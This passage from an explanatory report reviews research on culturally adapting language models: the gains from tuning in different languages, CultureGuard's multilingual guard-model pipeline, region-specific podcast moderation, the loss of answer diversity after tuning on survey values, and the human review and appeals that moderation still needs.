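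The advantage also depended on the size of the model. With 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 scored 65.1 on the Arabic tasks untuned, 67.2 with the prompt and 67.6 with CultureManager. Tuning on survey values lowered the score to 63.3. But in Bengali, the larger model scored only 33.0 untuned, and CultureManager raised this to 50.7. Tuning for the task may therefore be most worthwhile in languages where the model is still weak.

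The router was more than 95% accurate on most tasks, but each culture in the moderation tests had its own language, so the router may have done little more than recognise Turkish or Bengali. A platform would also need to distinguish posts from cultures that share a language, such as Morocco and Iraq, or Singapore and Australia. Nobody checked the training examples individually, so they could contain mistakes from web pages or GPT-4o.

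Cultural tuning may also improve open-ended answers. *AlignCultura* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) tested models with 1,500 English questions sorted by UNESCO's categories of culture. An answer failed if it stereotyped people, treated a varied culture as uniform, avoided cultural detail or applied a norm in the wrong setting. The best culturally tuned model, CulturePark, failed 36.4% of the time, compared with 54.9% for Qwen3-8B, which had no such tuning.

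Automated judges scored the answers. About half of the questions concern festivals, so the results are less informative about everyday life. A stronger general model could also be a good alternative to tuning. Claude 3 Opus, without special cultural tuning, scored 50.3 on the study's overall measure, slightly above CulturePark's 49.1.

### Training a guard model

A guard model checks users' messages to another model and that model's replies. Many guard models work best in English, and translating their training data leaves the American details in place. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-stage process, developed at NVIDIA, that is meant to fix this.

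In the first stage, a language model identifies the culturally specific examples in an English safety dataset, about a quarter of the total. In the second, another model adapts these to each target culture. For instance, a request for a fake American Social Security card becomes a request for a fake Aadhaar card, an Indian identity document. Google Translate then translates all the examples into eight languages. In the last stage, software translates each example back into English and discards it if its safety label has changed. A language model also removes poor translations.

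The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the data and measured its average F1 for harmful content across several tests. A similar guard model trained on English data scored 64.2. Translated data alone gave a score of 81.7, and cultural adaptation raised it to 82.8. The final model, which added examples of attempts to bypass safety rules and stricter filtering, reached 84.2.

Most of the improvement came from training in more languages, and only about one point from cultural adaptation. Training in a few varied languages also improved results in other languages. On a test of harmful requests in 17 languages, the score rose from 79.1 with two training languages to 84.3 with four, and adding more improved it only slightly.

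One of the checks may explain why adaptation added so little. After adapting an example, the researchers kept it only if a panel of models gave it the same safety label as the American original. This removes bad adaptations, but also any example that is harmless in one country and offensive in another. So the guard model can learn that people in India have different identity documents, but not that they might judge the same joke differently. The researchers also adapted the examples in English, before translating them, so they couldn't add much local slang.

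### Adapting moderation to a region

*Enhancing Content Moderation with Culturally-Aware Models* (Chan, Redondo García and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that could learn such differences. Using data from a large podcast platform, the researchers trained a separate model for each region in three steps. Each model first learned to summarise popular local news, then to reproduce local moderators' reasons for their decisions, and finally to decide whether an excerpt broke the rules. The news was meant to give each model knowledge of current politics and disputes that its original training lacked.

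The researchers had enough rule-breaking excerpts to test the models in four English-speaking markets. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random rule-breaking excerpt above a random acceptable one, where 0.5 is guessing. The American model did best on American content (0.948) and the British model on British content (0.880). But the American model beat the Canadian one on Canadian content, 0.891 to 0.839, and no model was clearly best on Australian content. Models trained on news from any region did better than the original model, so part of the benefit may have come from newer information.

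Ten local reviewers also ranked explanations from different models. The local model was the most frequent first choice in Britain, Canada and the United States, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

One example shows both the value of local news and the weakness of these explanations. An excerpt from an Australian podcast criticised the Voice, a proposal for Indigenous representation in the constitution. Local moderators had marked it as acceptable but worth watching. The American model gave it a 13% chance of breaking the rules, and the Australian model gave it 45%. The Australian model's explanation identified the political dispute but was hard to follow in places.

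The category "acceptable but worth watching" is useful because it lets local moderators warn a platform about a new phrase or dispute before the rules cover it. The results also suggest that local knowledge matters most for hate and medical misinformation. The American model's scores for these differed noticeably between American and foreign content, while its scores for incitement to harm hardly differed.

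### How tuning can erase differences

Tuning can make a model's answers more accurate on average but less varied. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) tuned six small models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, then asked the models to answer as particular people, described by details such as country, age, sex and education. To measure alignment, they used the same kind of soft score as AlKhamissi and colleagues. Their diversity score measured how much the answers differed between personas from different countries.

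Alignment rose in all six models, by up to about 12 points. But diversity fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11, compared with 37.9 for real people. On a question about trust in people of another nationality, 54% of human respondents chose "trust somewhat", while nearly all the tuned models always answered "do not trust very much".

A soft score can reward a model for always choosing the middle answer. Suppose four people answer 1, 2, 4 and 5 on a five-point question. A model that gives the right mix of answers but assigns them to people at random scores 0.56 on average. A model that answers 3 every time scores 0.63, although nobody chose 3.

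The diversity score compares people from different countries, so it doesn't directly measure variety within one culture. That variety seems to have disappeared too. Human respondents used an average of 3.6 different options per question, while the tuned models used between 1.1 and 1.7. A model that gives almost everyone the same answer can't show much disagreement among Nigerians or among Russians. Tuning also made the models less accurate for some people. For one Nigerian persona, a Qwen model's alignment fell from 51.5 to 37.6.

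The study covers only models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, one kind of tuning and multiple-choice answers. Its results are still a good reason to report the spread of answers alongside the average, because a chatbot that has learned one "Nigerian" answer could have a better average score while serving many Nigerians worse.

### What people still have to do

Automated methods can't supply local knowledge that nobody has written down or decide which members of a community to listen to. People can help with both by writing the training data. Volunteers from many countries wrote the Aya dataset, and Sahu and colleagues found cultural content in 68% of its samples, compared with 12% of Dolci's. Aya is much smaller than the standard datasets, so it can supplement but not replace them.

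Communities should also write tests, because translated tests miss local customs. This needn't be very expensive, since XL-SafetyBench relied on only two native speakers per country. Including more people, especially from minorities, would be better. Keeping some questions private would also help, so that developers can't train on them.

Moderation needs local reviewers who know the dialect as well as the language. They can spot a new insult before it appears in any training set, and their decisions provide the standard for judging a model. Meta's staff cuts may therefore make its mistakes harder to detect and correct.

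Appeals let users explain a joke or a reclaimed slur. If the model that misread the post also decides the appeal, it may well repeat the mistake. A person who knows the community should decide the difficult cases, and the platform should offer the appeal form in the user's language.

Since appeals reveal only some of the mistakes, platforms also need to check random samples in each language and publish the results. In the earlier example of a platform that replaced its reviewers with models, the error rate in Tamil rose from 8% to 14%. Checking 500 random decisions by the reviewers and 500 by the models would measure these rates to within about two and three percentage points respectively, which is enough to detect the rise. Doing this for 50 languages would take 50,000 checks. Two reviewers should judge each post separately, so that the platform can also report how often local people disagree.

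None of the studies of prompting, tuning or guard models described here tested its remedy in a live product. Chan and colleagues came closest, with real podcasts and the platform's own moderators, but their moderation tool was only a prototype. Meta uses language models in live moderation, but its published averages don't show how well the models work in each language.

A live trial of regional moderation would be fairly simple to design. A platform could randomly send some Tamil posts to its usual model and others to a regionally adapted one, then have Tamil-speaking reviewers check samples from both without knowing which model made each decision. It could also compare how many users successfully appealed each model's decisions. Similarly, a chatbot developer could give some users a version that asks where an event is taking place, and check whether they correct its advice less often than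 other users do.
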